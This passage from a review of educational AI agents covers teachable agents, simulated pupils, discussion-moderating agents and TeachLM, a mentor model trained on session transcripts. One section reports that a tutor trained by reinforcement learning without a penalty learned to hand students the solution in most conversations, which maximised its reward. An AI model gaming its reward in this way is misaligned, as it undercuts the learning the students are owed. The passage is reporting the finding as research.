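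Yet the extra effort did not raise test scores, which averaged 0.85 out of 2 per question for the teachers and 0.95 for the others. Chase and colleagues had expected little difference, because the session lasted only an hour and the material was meant for eighth-graders. The comparison is also less controlled than in the first study, because only the teachers' maps could answer questions. *Teaching without learning*, a poster from Lund University about 94 Swedish fifth- and sixth-graders, likewise found no correlation between the strength of the protégé effect and scores on a knowledge test.

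### A pupil that already knows the subject

With a language model as the pupil, learners can explain in their own words, use examples and answer questions that nobody wrote in advance. *Teach AI How to Code* (2023) had 15 novices try this with ChatGPT. Playing the teacher got them to explain, but they mostly stated what they already knew, and the paper concluded that the agent should ask more "why" and "how" questions. It also found that the agent's knowledge needs to be limited. Betty cannot answer a question if the links are missing, whereas a language model has usually learned the subject in training. Song and colleagues warn that if the pupil seems too competent, learners may stop explaining and checking and just accept its answers.

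The easiest remedy is to tell the model to act as if it doesn't know the topic. In *Chrysalis*, Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025) built a system at the University of Waterloo that can either tutor a student or be taught by one. When a student is teaching, GPT-4o is told, "You do not know anything about" the topic, and must answer only from what the student has said. This works for any topic and takes minutes to set up. But the model abandoned its role in one conversation, even after the team had refined the wording through repeated trials.

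Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, call this kind of failure "competence leakage". They studied simulated children that teachers use to practise questioning. One, Raphael, is a third-grader who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so that 325 − 74 becomes 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would remain if 30 were taken from 325, Raphael should have answered 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. In another conversation it described its mistake as always taking the smaller digit from the larger, which a child who still had the misconception could not have done.

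The model can also portray a student as more confused than it should. When asked to take 70 from 120, it answered "I don't know", although Raphael's method gives 150. The teacher could have learned far more about Raphael's thinking from an answer of 150 than from "I don't know".

Too much knowledge was the more common fault. The researchers had selected subtraction conversations that each contained at least one lapse, and 67% of the lapses involved knowledge or methods that Raphael should not have had. In another 12%, he suddenly noticed his error or learned from the teacher. The researchers then recreated the moments when the model had shown too much competence. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played Raphael, failed again 62% of the time when it received only the teacher's question, and between 70% and 90% of the time when it also received a conversation leading up to the question. Because the model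 had already failed at these moments, the figures don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. They do suggest that testing a simulated pupil with single questions will make it look more reliable than it is. More capable models generally did better. Having GPT-5.5 reason for longer did not help, and it slightly increased failures in conversations.

A second method is to keep a separate record of what the pupil has been taught. The agent in *Who You Explain To Matters* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each explanation and adds it to the record if it is good enough. It moves from remembering definitions to understanding, applying and then analysing them, and at each turn it summarises what it has "learned" and asks a new question. This paces the lesson, but GPT-4o both judges the explanations and writes the replies, and it still has all its own knowledge, so it can fill a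 gap in a loose explanation without the learner noticing. The check has a drawback even when it works properly. Wrong explanations never enter the record, so the learner doesn't see the pupil act on a mistake and reach an absurd result, which is perhaps the most useful thing that Betty does.

Song and colleagues tried to remove the knowledge itself through machine unlearning, which is further training to suppress selected knowledge. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python programming. They trained the model to favour plausible wrong answers on the chosen topics, and used other questions to preserve the rest of its knowledge. The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% when the researchers used 10% of the questions on the chosen topics for unlearning, and below 50% when they used 40% or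 more.

A model trained in this way may give confident wrong answers where a beginner would simply not know. In one example, it answered that a Python command for linking two errors was meant to hide the first one from attackers. A second language model, acting as coach, explained the mistake, and after further training on such explanations the pupil answered the same question correctly. Teaching this pupil therefore means retraining it during the lesson. It recovered only partially, and after heavier unlearning it gave wrong answers for long stretches despite the coaching. This could easily discourage a human teacher, though no human taught it in this study. Song and colleagues say that their agents behave more like novices than prompted ones do, but they compared them with the unmodified model and left the comparison with prompted novices to future work.

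### Do people learn from teaching a language model?

The most favourable result comes from music theory. In *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains*, Jin, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 28 Chinese university students the same two days of online lessons. Then 16 of them analysed a movement of a Mozart sonata with an agent playing a novice, while 12 worked alone with the course materials and recorded lectures. The agent group averaged 57.3 on the final test and the control group 50.1, although the agent group had started about three points lower. Adjusted for starting scores, the averages were 59.7 and 46.9. This adjustment widens the gap by more than five points to correct for a three-point difference, which is hard to reconcile with the reported spread of scores, so the unadjusted gap is the safer figure. Four people also dropped out of the control group,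 and the paper does not report random assignment.

It is also doubtful how much of the gain came from teaching. In one example, the agent named the four notes it could see in the right hand and asked which chord they formed, picking out the relevant notes for the student much as a Socratic tutor would. Students who used the agent reported less mental effort than those who worked alone, whereas the protégé effect should increase effort.

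*Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026) tested memory over a longer period. Ten university students studied English words they had previously got wrong, some with a language-model pupil and others with a system that had no pupil. With the pupil, they corrected a sentence that misused the word and then spent three minutes explaining the correction. Scores for the two methods were about equal on an immediate test, but were higher for teaching after three and seven days. Ten students are too few to establish that teaching improved retention, however, and each test had only ten words. Individual results also varied widely, and one participant, who found the teaching system stressful, scored 60 percentage points lower with it on one test. Several students complained that the pupil kept repeating its questions, probably in part because the researchers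 had set the model to always choose its most likely words.

The larger experiment by Xu, Zhang and colleagues found no gain in learning. They gave 96 American adults 15 minutes to study supply and demand, then asked them to explain a problem about the postal service over five rounds of conversation. Each person talked to a novice pupil, a friendly peer, a challenger who questioned their reasoning, or a bot that did little more than acknowledge their messages. Scores on a 20-question test did not differ significantly among the four groups. People with the novice wrote more than those with the peer or the minimal bot, and went back to the study material more often than those with the peer. They also felt under more pressure than people with the peer or the challenger. One of them worried about "easily deceiving the chatbot" with information they weren't sure of. As in the second Betty study,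 people who taught did more work in a single short session but did not score better.

In *Learning by Teaching* (2025), computer science students taught language models in four assignments of a university course. They did significantly better on assignments and projects than earlier cohorts, but not on exams. However, they may also have had better AI tools for their coursework than those cohorts did, which would produce the same pattern.

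Chrysalis allows the most direct comparison between teaching an agent and being tutored by one. Arun and colleagues had 36 computer science students, most in their early twenties, teach the agent one topic and then be tutored by it on another. Their courses had already covered both topics, which included neural networks and the transformer design behind language models. The researchers alternated which topic students taught, but everyone taught first, so tiredness or a fresher memory of the tutoring could have affected their opinions. Each conversation was meant to last at least 25 minutes.

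The study's learning test was too easy to be informative, with a median score of 10 out of 10 on both topics, so its useful evidence is about the students' experience. Of the 31 students who completed the surveys, 14 rated tutoring higher, 10 rated teaching higher, and 7 rated them equally. The difference was not significant. Students wrote about twice as many words when teaching (a median of 565, compared with 284), as one would expect when they had to do the explaining.

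Arun and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for messages in which students admitted the limits of their understanding or were open to correction. It identified 24% of messages to the tutor as doing this, but only 10% of messages to the pupil. Noticing gaps in one's knowledge is one of the main ways teaching is supposed to help, so the lower figure is a little worrying. The researchers attribute the difference to people finding it more acceptable to express uncertainty as a student than as a teacher. If so, the students may have noticed gaps without mentioning them to the agent.

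## Agents that collaborate in discussion and storytelling

Betty and the agents that followed her each worked with one learner at a time. When several pupils share an agent, they are also meant to learn from each other, and the agent can hinder this by talking or helping too much.

The first agents for groups mostly led pupils to a set conclusion through a scripted sequence of questions. Dyke, Adamson and colleagues, in *Enhancing Scientific Reasoning and Discussion with Conversational Agents*, credit these "knowledge construction dialogues" with learning gains in science, mathematics and engineering. But designers had to write a new sequence for every topic, and it fitted poorly with pupils' own ideas. For example, if an agent asks why a test strip changed colour, one pupil might answer, a second disagree, and a third wonder whether water moved too. The sequence only allows for the first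 reply, so the agent's next question cuts off the other two pupils.

Dyke and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, tried giving the agent a discussion leader's techniques instead of a line of reasoning. The techniques came from "academically productive talk", a way of running classroom discussion that Michaels, O'Connor and Resnick based on more than 15 years of observation. The teacher asks pupils to restate a classmate's point in their own words, say whether they agree with it and why, add to it, or explain how they reached their own view. The teacher may also "revoice" a remark by rephrasing it more clearly and asking whether that is what the pupil meant. Apart from revoicing, these techniques require no knowledge of the subject, so an agent can use them whatever direction the discussion takes.

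### Choosing the moment

Timing the agent's requests turned out to be harder than wording them. *Towards Academically Productive Talk Supported by Conversational Agents* (Dyke, Adamson and colleagues, 2011) describes a first trial in which 50 ninth-graders discussed diffusion and osmosis in groups of three for 20 minutes. In some groups the agent made requests directly, such as asking John to restate what Ann had said. In others it asked Susan to ask John, because pupils in a pilot had reacted badly to such requests from a tutor and the researchers hoped they would take them better from a classmate. In the remaining groups the agent only gave instructions for the activity.

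Pupils using the indirect version averaged about half a statement of reasoning each, compared with 2 for the direct version and 1.6 for the groups that had only instructions. Only the difference between the direct and indirect versions was statistically significant. In one transcript, the agent told a group to move on to the next experiment, a pupil typed "The world is going to end in 2012", and the agent told a second pupil to ask a third to build on that remark. The third pupil wrote, "I'm so confused!" One part of the software controlled the timetable while another chose the discussion moves, and the two repeatedly conflicted.

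In the redesigned agent, each part of the software adds proposed messages to a queue, with a priority and an expiry time, and a coordinator chooses which to send. After the agent rephrases a pupil's remark, the coordinator delays other messages long enough for the group to respond. Instructions for the next experiment can be sent later, but a low-priority prompt, such as one inviting a quiet pupil to speak, may expire before it is sent.

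The agent decides what to rephrase by comparing each message with 64 correct statements that the researchers developed with teachers. The comparison allows for synonyms and produces a cosine score like AutoTutor's. If the score passes a threshold and the agent has not used that statement before, it offers the statement as a rewording. One pupil wrote a long, tangled explanation of why the strip would change colour, and the agent suggested "the glucose can pass through the cell membrane." The pupil replied, "yeah you could say that". AutoTutor would have used such a match to mark a point as covered and move on, whereas this agent uses it to give the group a clearer sentence to argue about.

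### Seven biology classes

The main trial tested revoicing alongside a second kind of support, praise. The agent looked for phrases that suggested a pupil was explaining, challenging or asking for reasons. It then praised the pupil in front of the group and, where appropriate, encouraged the others to respond. Dyke and colleagues randomly assigned 78 pupils in seven ninth-grade classes to groups of three, and gave each group revoicing, praise, both or neither. Every group spent 20 minutes explaining which substances pass through the wall of a tube that stands in for a cell membrane. Pupils took one test before the activity, another straight after it, and a third after a class discussion led by their teacher. The researchers dropped three groups with absent members, which left 69 pupils.

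| Support from the agent | Before | After the group activity | After the class discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Praise only | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Revoicing only | 11% | 21% | 28% |
| Both | 11% | 18% | 23% |

Revoicing raised scores on the second test by 0.34 SD after adjustment for the first, while praise had no significant effect. By the third test, no significant difference remained, and the researchers think the other pupils caught up during the class discussion. The 0.34 estimate is also less reliable than it appears, because the analysis counted three part-scores for each pupil as separate observations. In the raw scores, groups with revoicing alone gained ten points, those with praise alone or with both gained seven, and those with neither gained five. In each class, a person, rather than the software, chose the messages for one group that received both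 kinds of support. These groups did no better, so more accurate matching would probably not have helped much.

Dyke and colleagues suggest that praise failed because it drew pupils into talking to the agent, whereas revoicing got them talking to each other. For each five minutes of the chat logs, they counted the correct explanations given by a pupil and by the pupil's partners. With revoicing, pupils gave no more explanations than they did without it, but they tended to give them at the same time as their partners. With praise, they gave more explanations, but the link with their partners' explanations was weaker, a difference just short of statistical significance.

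### Moderator or team member

A language model can join a discussion without a list of prepared statements. In *PeerGPT*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran two workshops of about two hours each, in which three children aged 11 or 12 worked on urban and environmental design problems for the year 2050. GPT-3.5, with a voice and the name Blue, moderated one team and was the engineer on the other.

As moderator, Blue introduced each stage, set the speaking order and summarised what the children said, and the stages ran more or less to time. But the children often ignored its longer messages. After Blue asked the group to share its findings, a boy playing with his stationery said, "What are we going to do?" The children also had less free discussion and tended to report their ideas one by one. When they hurried a teammate to speak, he fell silent, and Blue did not intervene in time. A human moderator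 would have been more likely to notice.

Blue fitted in better as the engineer. The children asked it for technical ideas, and the boy who was moderating passed these on to the group. After Blue suggested a structure that could keep growing upwards, for instance, he asked the others what they thought. But Blue's replies were sometimes late. Once the children began building a prototype, they communicated mostly through short remarks and gestures, which Blue could not follow, and they often ignored its suggestions.

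As moderator, Blue produced 129 of the 583 segments of talk, or 22%. As engineer, it produced 57 and the children produced 369, which doesn't add up to the paper's stated total of 612. Its share was lower as engineer, as one would expect when a child runs the meeting. The workshops had only one group in each role and no test of learning, so they are best read as a source of design ideas.

### Writing a story with a child

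Orsen, a storytelling agent built by Ong and colleagues, lets the child control the plot. They tried it with 44 children aged 7 to 11 in the Philippines, first by voice and then by text. Orsen follows hand-written rules and does not use a language model. Some of its lines are fixed and would fit any story, like "What happens next?", but it can also ask about something the child has mentioned or suggest an event using stored facts about the world, many of which came from 11 Disney princess stories. When one child's story about a robot stalled, Orsen asked how big the robot was, and the child wrote, "Robot is big since it is super".

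Orsen misunderstood something in every recorded conversation. When one story featured a dog named Pepper, Orsen remarked that pepper is a seasoning. In another, it mistook the word "I" for a character's name and asked, "How old is I?" Children were surprisingly tolerant of these mistakes and usually carried on. They differed more in what they wanted from a partner. Confident storytellers preferred a listener, and some liked being treated as the expert. Others welcomed plot ideas, while the shyest needed help to begin.

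A language model would very probably have identified Pepper as a dog, but it could also have written the whole story. Ong and colleagues observe that when people write stories with language models, the model usually does most of the composing and the person writes prompts. Orsen was too limited to take over, so a designer who replaced it with a language model would have to limit the model deliberately, perhaps to one suggested sentence at a time. The designer could also borrow from the last version of Orsen, which phrases its suggestions as questions that the child can refuse, such as "What if 'There was a dog in the park'?" It is unknown whether this makes children better storytellers, since the study had no comparison group and did not test their writing.

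### Agents that disagree on purpose

Language models tend to go along with whatever a person proposes, which makes them weak partners in an argument. *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* tested GPT-4 agents based on "constructive controversy", a classroom method in which partners with opposing views argue to reach the best joint answer rather than to win. Each of 144 undergraduates worked online with two agents, one after the other. The student took a side on a question such as whether good intentions excuse bad outcomes, and the agent started from the opposite side. Their joint task was to prepare three arguments for the student's side.

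One agent had only an opposing view and the shared goal, and it gave way when students simply told it what to do. The other was more persistent. A separate run of the model monitored its conversation. If the agent and student had argued too little, this monitor instructed the agent to keep disagreeing, and once they had covered the issue, it instructed the agent to look for common ground.

Students exchanged more messages with the persistent agent, but their arguments were no better. The researchers sorted the students into 77 who mainly wanted to get the task done and 67 who enjoyed a challenge. The task-minded students produced less varied arguments with the persistent agent and felt less in control. One complained that it "gets sidetracked and gets off-topic criticizing your arguments". But 56 of the 67 who enjoyed a challenge preferred the persistent agent. The sorting relied partly on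 students' comments about the two agents, so some of this difference in preference comes from how the groups were defined. The study also had no students working alone or with a human partner, so it can't show that either agent was better than no agent.

### A peer who knows less

An agent presented as less knowledgeable than the group can also prompt discussion. In *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Collaboration and Systems Thinking*, Nguyen (2022) had groups of high-school students discuss marine ecosystems with a chatbot that came in two versions, one resembling an expert and the other a less knowledgeable peer. *Let's teach Kibot* (2022), an article from the same project, covers 52 students in 18 groups. Students made each kind of discussion move about as often with one version as with the other, but in different sequences. With the peer, they asked questions and built on each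 other's ideas, much as if they were tutoring it. With the expert, they responded to its prompt and then gave their reasoning, as they might with a teacher. When the chatbot misunderstood them, groups rephrased and explained themselves more often to the peer than to the expert.

A later experiment by Nguyen compared a peer agent with a teaching agent. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues report in *Exploring the Design of Pedagogical Agent Roles in Collaborative STEM+C Learning* that the peer agent drew more "transactive" exchanges, in which students build on a partner's idea. Students learned with both agents, so the extra exchanges don't establish that the peer was the better teacher. Nguyen connects such exchanges with a deeper understanding of ecosystems, but understanding could also lead to more exchanges, because students who understand more have more to build on.

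### When the agent takes over the group

*Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) lists free-riding, in which some members leave the work to the rest, among the reasons why group work is hard to run well. With an agent in the group, all the pupils can free-ride at once by leaving the work to it. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) describes a related danger, that an assertive agent may settle a dispute so efficiently that pupils never have to negotiate. The group may then hand in an excellent plan without its members having had to persuade one another.

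Groups may also check an AI's work less carefully than individuals do. Nizamani and Nizamani (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, followed 96 undergraduates through six computing assignments, some done alone and some in teams. The proportion of students who tested AI-written code was 19.4 percentage points lower in team assignments. Each student may have assumed that a teammate would test it. But use of language models also fell, by 42.7 points at the first team assignment, so testing may have dropped partly because fewer students had AI-written code to test.

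Even when a group produces good work and its students are satisfied, a language model may have made most of the contributions. In *CollaClassroom* (Sayeed, Saiem and colleagues, 2025), 12 Bangladeshi university students studied in small groups with a model in their shared chat. Students who felt that the model supported equal participation also tended to see it as a meaningful contributor (correlation 0.86). They could have given those answers after a lively discussion or after one in which the model did most of the contributing.

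A better study would randomly assign groups to work with or without the agent and record who responds to whom. Suppose the pupils in each group write 60 messages, and 45 of these respond to a classmate in a typical group without the agent but only 20 do in a typical group with it. The agent has then displaced conversation between pupils, even though they wrote just as much. Using five-minute counts, as the biology trial did, takes less work but only approximates this measure. The counts can mislead, since two pupils may offer explanations at the same moment only because the agent has just questioned them both.

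Researchers could find out who did the work by tracing each idea in the finished product to whoever raised it first and noting whether the pupils changed it. Each pupil should then take a test alone, without the agent. If groups with the agent hand in better work than groups without it, but their members score no better on the test, the agent has probably done some of the thinking for them, which is cognitive offloading by a whole group. Individual tests are just as necessary when pupils work in pairs with a tutor such as Gemini, since one pupil may do all the thinking.

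Labelling thousands of messages by hand is slow. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026) uses language models to label sentences from pupils' group work in mathematics, with categories that include disagreeing, adding to an idea and revoicing. Some of these are hard for a model to recognise. In tests on teachers' talk, *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025) found moderate to substantial reliability for requests to respond to a classmate's idea, but mostly poor or fair reliability for revoicing and for pressing pupils to explain their reasoning. People would therefore need to check a sample of the labels. An agent that uses a model to decide when to step in would make the same mistakes during the lesson.

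An agent could also count how often each member speaks and use this to bring a quiet member back in. Hyo Jin Do and colleagues (2022) found that a private message naming the person worked best. Participants found it less embarrassing when the agent went through another group member, which suggests that the indirect requests in the first biology trial may have failed more because of bad timing than because the idea was wrong. Embarrassment also came up when Cohn and colleagues interviewed three students about what they wanted from a peer agent. None asked for help with collaborating, and one said it would be "embarrassing to get called out".

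## TeachLM: a model trained on mentoring conversations

A mentor stays with a learner for much longer than a tutor who helps with one exercise. The project is usually the learner's own idea, so nobody can list the expected answers in advance. The mentor first has to find out what the learner knows, wants and can realistically finish. Over the following weeks, the mentor helps the learner narrow the idea, plan the work and revise it, and ideally lets the learner do much of the talking.

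Polygence, an American company, sells this kind of help to high-school students. It pairs each student with a mentor, usually a graduate student or someone with a doctorate, for about ten one-hour video sessions over four to six months. One student built a cardboard wind tunnel, and another recorded a podcast about the neuroscience of dementia. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) used the company's archive of more than 100,000 hours of these sessions to train a language model as a mentor.

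The TeachLM paper also uses the conversations to study how mentors spend their time. Sessions from 195 completed projects were split into 24,587 segments of about five minutes each, and software sorted the segments by activity. Building rapport took up to a quarter of the first session and up to a tenth of the last. Mentors and students settled most of the project's goals early on, but still spent 10% to 20% of their time on goals halfway through. Explaining the subject and helping with technical work such as code, the activities most like tutoring, took only about a quarter of the time overall. An agent that copies the other things mentors do also has to build a relationship with the student, which brings a risk of emotional reliance.

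### PolyPilot, a mentor made from instructions

Polygence first tried to build its mentor without training a model. In early 2024 it launched PolyPilot, which ran on GPT-4 and led students through five stages, from describing their interests to presenting the finished work. Each stage had its own instructions, and the software loaded the next set when it detected that a stage was complete.

As the team added rules for each new situation, the instructions soon grew to 500 to 1,000 words per stage, and GPT-4 did not follow all of them. The team then split the stages into smaller steps with 200 to 300 words each, which helped somewhat. It also added checkpoints where a human tutor decided whether a student was ready to move on. The model still did not reliably follow even simple instructions, such as keeping replies short or varying the number of questions. After 71 students had used PolyPilot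 and the team had tried several newer models, it concluded in early 2025 that instructions alone could not make a model match a human mentor.

Perczel and colleagues blame the way developers train general-purpose models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on sample replies and on people's choices between replies. The people who write and rate these replies are typically told to prefer complete answers that settle the matter in few turns.

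Suppose a student writes, "I want to do something about phones and sleep." A reply with five possible topics, a method and a timetable looks complete, and the student can just pick a topic. A mentor might instead ask what made the student think of sleep, and whether they know anyone who would fill in a survey. By the raters' standard, that reply leaves the request unanswered and requires another turn. But the student's answer could show whether the project is feasible, and working it out is part of learning to do research.

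### Training on the transcripts

The team made TeachLM by further training two existing models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on transcripts of real sessions. Separate audio tracks for mentor and student made it possible to identify who was speaking. A language model then corrected the punctuation, removed interjections such as "uh-huh" and merged consecutive remarks by the same person. It also removed or reworded the mentors' personal anecdotes and other details that might identify them. This protects the mentors' privacy and presumably makes TeachLM less likely to invent a life story, but it loses some of what mentors use to build rapport.

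The method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Here, training makes the words that the mentor actually said more likely. For a mentor's turn with the words w₁ to wₙ, following a conversation C, training reduces the quantity

loss = −[log P(w₁ | C) + log P(w₂ | C, w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | C, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

The mentor's next word adds 2.3 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.7 once the probability reaches 0.5. The team used a parameter-efficient version of this training, which adjusts only a small number of parameters.

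TeachLM learns from mentoring conversations, so nobody has to describe good mentoring in rules, which is where PolyPilot failed. But training by imitation treats everything the mentor said as correct, so if a mentor lectured for ten minutes or missed a student's confusion, the model becomes more likely to do the same.

### Six measures of a mentoring conversation

The team compared models with human mentors on six measures. The figures for human mentors come from 80,000 hours of Polygence sessions. To test the models, the team trained another language model on the students' side of the transcripts and had it play ten different students, usually in ten conversations each. The results therefore depend on how realistic these simulated students are.

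| Measure | Human mentors | Most ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | About 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per mentor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn, in turns with a question | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before wrapping up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Known facts about the student uncovered | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding skill before a coding project | Almost always | 50–80% of the time |

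Even the human mentors did about 70% of the talking. The fifth measure is based on a list of everything the student revealed in the original session, such as goals or previous courses. It is the percentage of that list that also comes out in the conversation with the model. The human score is 100% because the list comes from the human conversation. A second human mentor would also miss some items and discover others not on the list, so the gap of more than 50 points exaggerates the models' weakness.

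Checking a student's coding experience has the clearest practical value. A student who has never programmed may lose weeks on a project that requires it, and about 20% of Polygence's coding projects run into problems with scope or skill even though mentors nearly always ask about coding experience.

Training improved both models on all six measures. The student's share of the conversation roughly doubled, conversations lasted about 50% more turns, and the number of questions settled at one or two per turn. The models also uncovered more about the student and checked coding skills more often, but they took much longer to learn this than to learn brevity. They still uncovered far less than 100% of the facts about the student.

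The six measures partly overlap. PolyPilot's human users contributed 10.5% of the words in their conversations with GPT-4, while students with human mentors contributed 29.9%. Yet the students' turns were about equally long, averaging 25.5 words with GPT-4 and 23.4 with a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students had a smaller share with GPT-4 because its turns were so long, at over 200 words if we work back from these averages. A model can therefore double the student's share just by shortening its replies, even if the student says no more in each turn.

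TeachLM was trained to imitate Polygence mentors, so it is also unsurprising that it became more like them. Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are only proxies, and that any model could in principle do well on them by following rules such as "always ask about the student's coding background". They compared TeachLM with off-the-shelf models, so we can't tell from the results whether it would beat one of those models with such rules in its instructions. None of the measures covers whether the advice is correct.

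Staff members also talked to the trained models while pretending to be students, and found them less wordy and better at asking about a student's background. But the paper says that even its authors are poor at impersonating students, which is why the team trained a model to do it.

### Instructions, examples, preferences and rewards

Instructions remain the easiest remedy, and they may still work with better models than the 2024 ones that failed in PolyPilot. Kumar, Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *METIS*, built a research mentor for undergraduates from instructions, a memory of the project and tools for searching papers and research guides. The instructions tell the model to work out which of six stages the student has reached, from having no idea to submitting a paper, and to fit its advice to that stage. On 90 single questions, language models used as judges chose METIS over Claude Sonnet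 4.5 in 71% of comparisons and over GPT-5 in 54%. Fifty testers rated their overall experience at 4.3 out of 5, but they had nothing to compare it with, and nobody measured learning.

METIS also shows how much results depend on the chosen measure. In its longer conversations, success meant scoring at least 1.6 out of 2, based mainly on clear, practical steps that suited the student's circumstances. GPT-5 reached that score with its first reply every time, while METIS needed 1.4 turns on average. A first reply that gives a full plan does very well on this test, but it would probably score poorly on TeachLM's measures because the model talks too much and asks too little.

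Supervised fine-tuning goes further than instructions but is not always better. In their survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) argue that it teaches a model the form of tutoring but not how to balance competing goals. They also cite evidence that training on tutoring dialogues can make a model less accurate. Only 15 of 88 studies in the survey trained a model specifically for tutoring. In *REAT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small model scored 80.6% for its teaching in simulated maths lessons with instructions alone and 80.8% after fine-tuning. It reached 82.8% when the software looked up notes on similar teaching situations and added them to the conversation. The scoring system may have favoured these notes, because it came from the same set of language-model critics that had helped to produce them.

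Preference training uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to give the better one. It suits teaching because several replies may all be correct while only some leave the student anything to do. The results depend heavily on who or what decides which reply is better. Preferences for complete answers helped to produce models that leave students too little to do, so tutoring researchers choose pairs differently. Adak and colleagues describe one method that penalises giving the answer directly, and another that favours replies after which a model of the student predicts a correct next response.

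Reinforcement learning lets the tutor hold whole conversations and rewards it for how they turn out. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did this with a small tutor model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a second language model that played the student. After each conversation about a maths problem, the student model answered the problem several times, and language-model judges decided whether the tutor had been helpful without giving away the solution. The reward was

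reward = s − λ if any judge rejected the conversation, and s otherwise

where s is the proportion of correct answers and λ is a penalty that the researchers choose. Suppose one tutor states the answer and the student then gets it right 90% of the time, while another only gives hints and the student succeeds 60% of the time. With no penalty, the first tutor earns 0.9 and the second 0.6, so training encourages giving the answer. With a penalty of 0.75, the first earns only 0.15, and training encourages hints. The changeover comes at a penalty of 0.3.

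For each training problem, the software ran eight conversations and made the replies in the more successful ones more likely. The researchers then tested the tutors on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Same model, supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 points | 36.0% |
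| Same model, preference training | 16.4 points | 35.6% |
| Same model, reinforcement learning, no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Same model, reinforcement learning, penalty 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Same model, reinforcement learning, penalty 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

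Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. A moderate penalty removed most of the leaks and kept about two-thirds of the gain. LearnLM almost never leaked, but the student hardly improved, so a tutor can also withhold too much. A higher penalty did not always reduce leaks, since a value of 1.0 led to more leaks than 0.75 did (18.4%).

The success rates are a poor measure of learning. The student model answered the same problem with the conversation still available, so copying a leaked answer counted as success. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that a real test would come later and use new problems, and that no real students took part. Their supervised model also imitated conversations written by a language model, so its poor result is only weak evidence against training on conversations with real mentors, as was done for TeachLM. Supervised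 fine-tuning may also have a side effect worth checking for, since the model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 86.8% to 79.5%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning lost less than a point.

Mentoring is harder to reward in training than maths tutoring, where software can check a response against a known answer within seconds. A project such as a podcast about dementia has no correct answer, and a bad choice of topic in the first session may not cause trouble until the sixth. Perczel and colleagues plan to add reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they would first need to decide what counts as a successful mentoring conversation.

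### Does more student talk mean better mentoring?

TeachLM's case for measuring talk time rests on a trial of human mentors at Polygence. In *M-Powering Teachers*, Demszky and Liu (2023) randomly assigned 414 mentors to receive automated feedback after their sessions or no feedback. The feedback covered how much the mentors talked and gave examples of moments when they had prompted the student to say more or built on the student's ideas. Mentors who received it did 69% of the talking, compared with 72% in the control group. They also built on students' ideas 9% more often and repeated students' words 6% more often.

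Their students were slightly more willing to recommend Polygence (by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale) and agreed more strongly that the programme had made them excited about their academic future (by 0.39 points). The proportion of projects that led to a publication or conference presentation did not change significantly, and the trial did not measure learning. The feedback also changed several habits at once, so the students may have been happier because their mentors listened more closely. A model that only writes shorter replies would match the change in talk time but not the closer listening.

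The same change in a student's share of the talk can come from different behaviour. *Does Feedback on Talk Time Increase Student Engagement?* (Demszky, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a meter that showed how much each person was talking in online maths tutoring. The student's share rose by about six percentage points whether only the tutor saw the meter or both did. When only tutors saw it, they talked 1.7 minutes less and students talked 0.7 minutes more. When both saw it, students talked 1.8 minutes more and explained their reasoning 24% more often than the control group. The Hechinger Report points out that the students who saw the meter also had worksheets and information sessions about the value of talking, and that the trial did not measure achievement. One tutor in the trial thought that a student who is lost, or new to a topic, may need the tutor to talk more.

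Reasoning can also increase without any change in talk time. In *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026), 1,030 volunteers taught small online groups preparing for the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Automated feedback to tutors led learners to express their reasoning 15% more often, but the tutors still did more than 90% of the talking, and practice-test scores did not improve. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, feedback to both tutors and learners raised practice-test scores even though tutors ended up talking more. These were group lessons for an exam, so the results may not carry over to one-to-one projects, but they give little reason to treat a student's share of the words as a sign of learning.

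Polygence has a commercial interest in TeachLM's results, because evidence that training on its transcripts makes models better mentors would raise the value of an archive that few competitors could match. Perczel is the company's chief executive and Chow its chief operating officer. Demszky worked on TeachLM as a consultant and had declared a financial relationship with the company in the 2023 trial. Polygence could also run a more demanding test, because it already records whether projects end in a paper, a podcast or a working device. It could randomly assign students to TeachLM or to an ordinary model with good instructions, then have outside experts judge the finished projects and ask the students to plan a new one without help.

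## Open chat and teacher-written guidance: trials in Turkey and at Harvard

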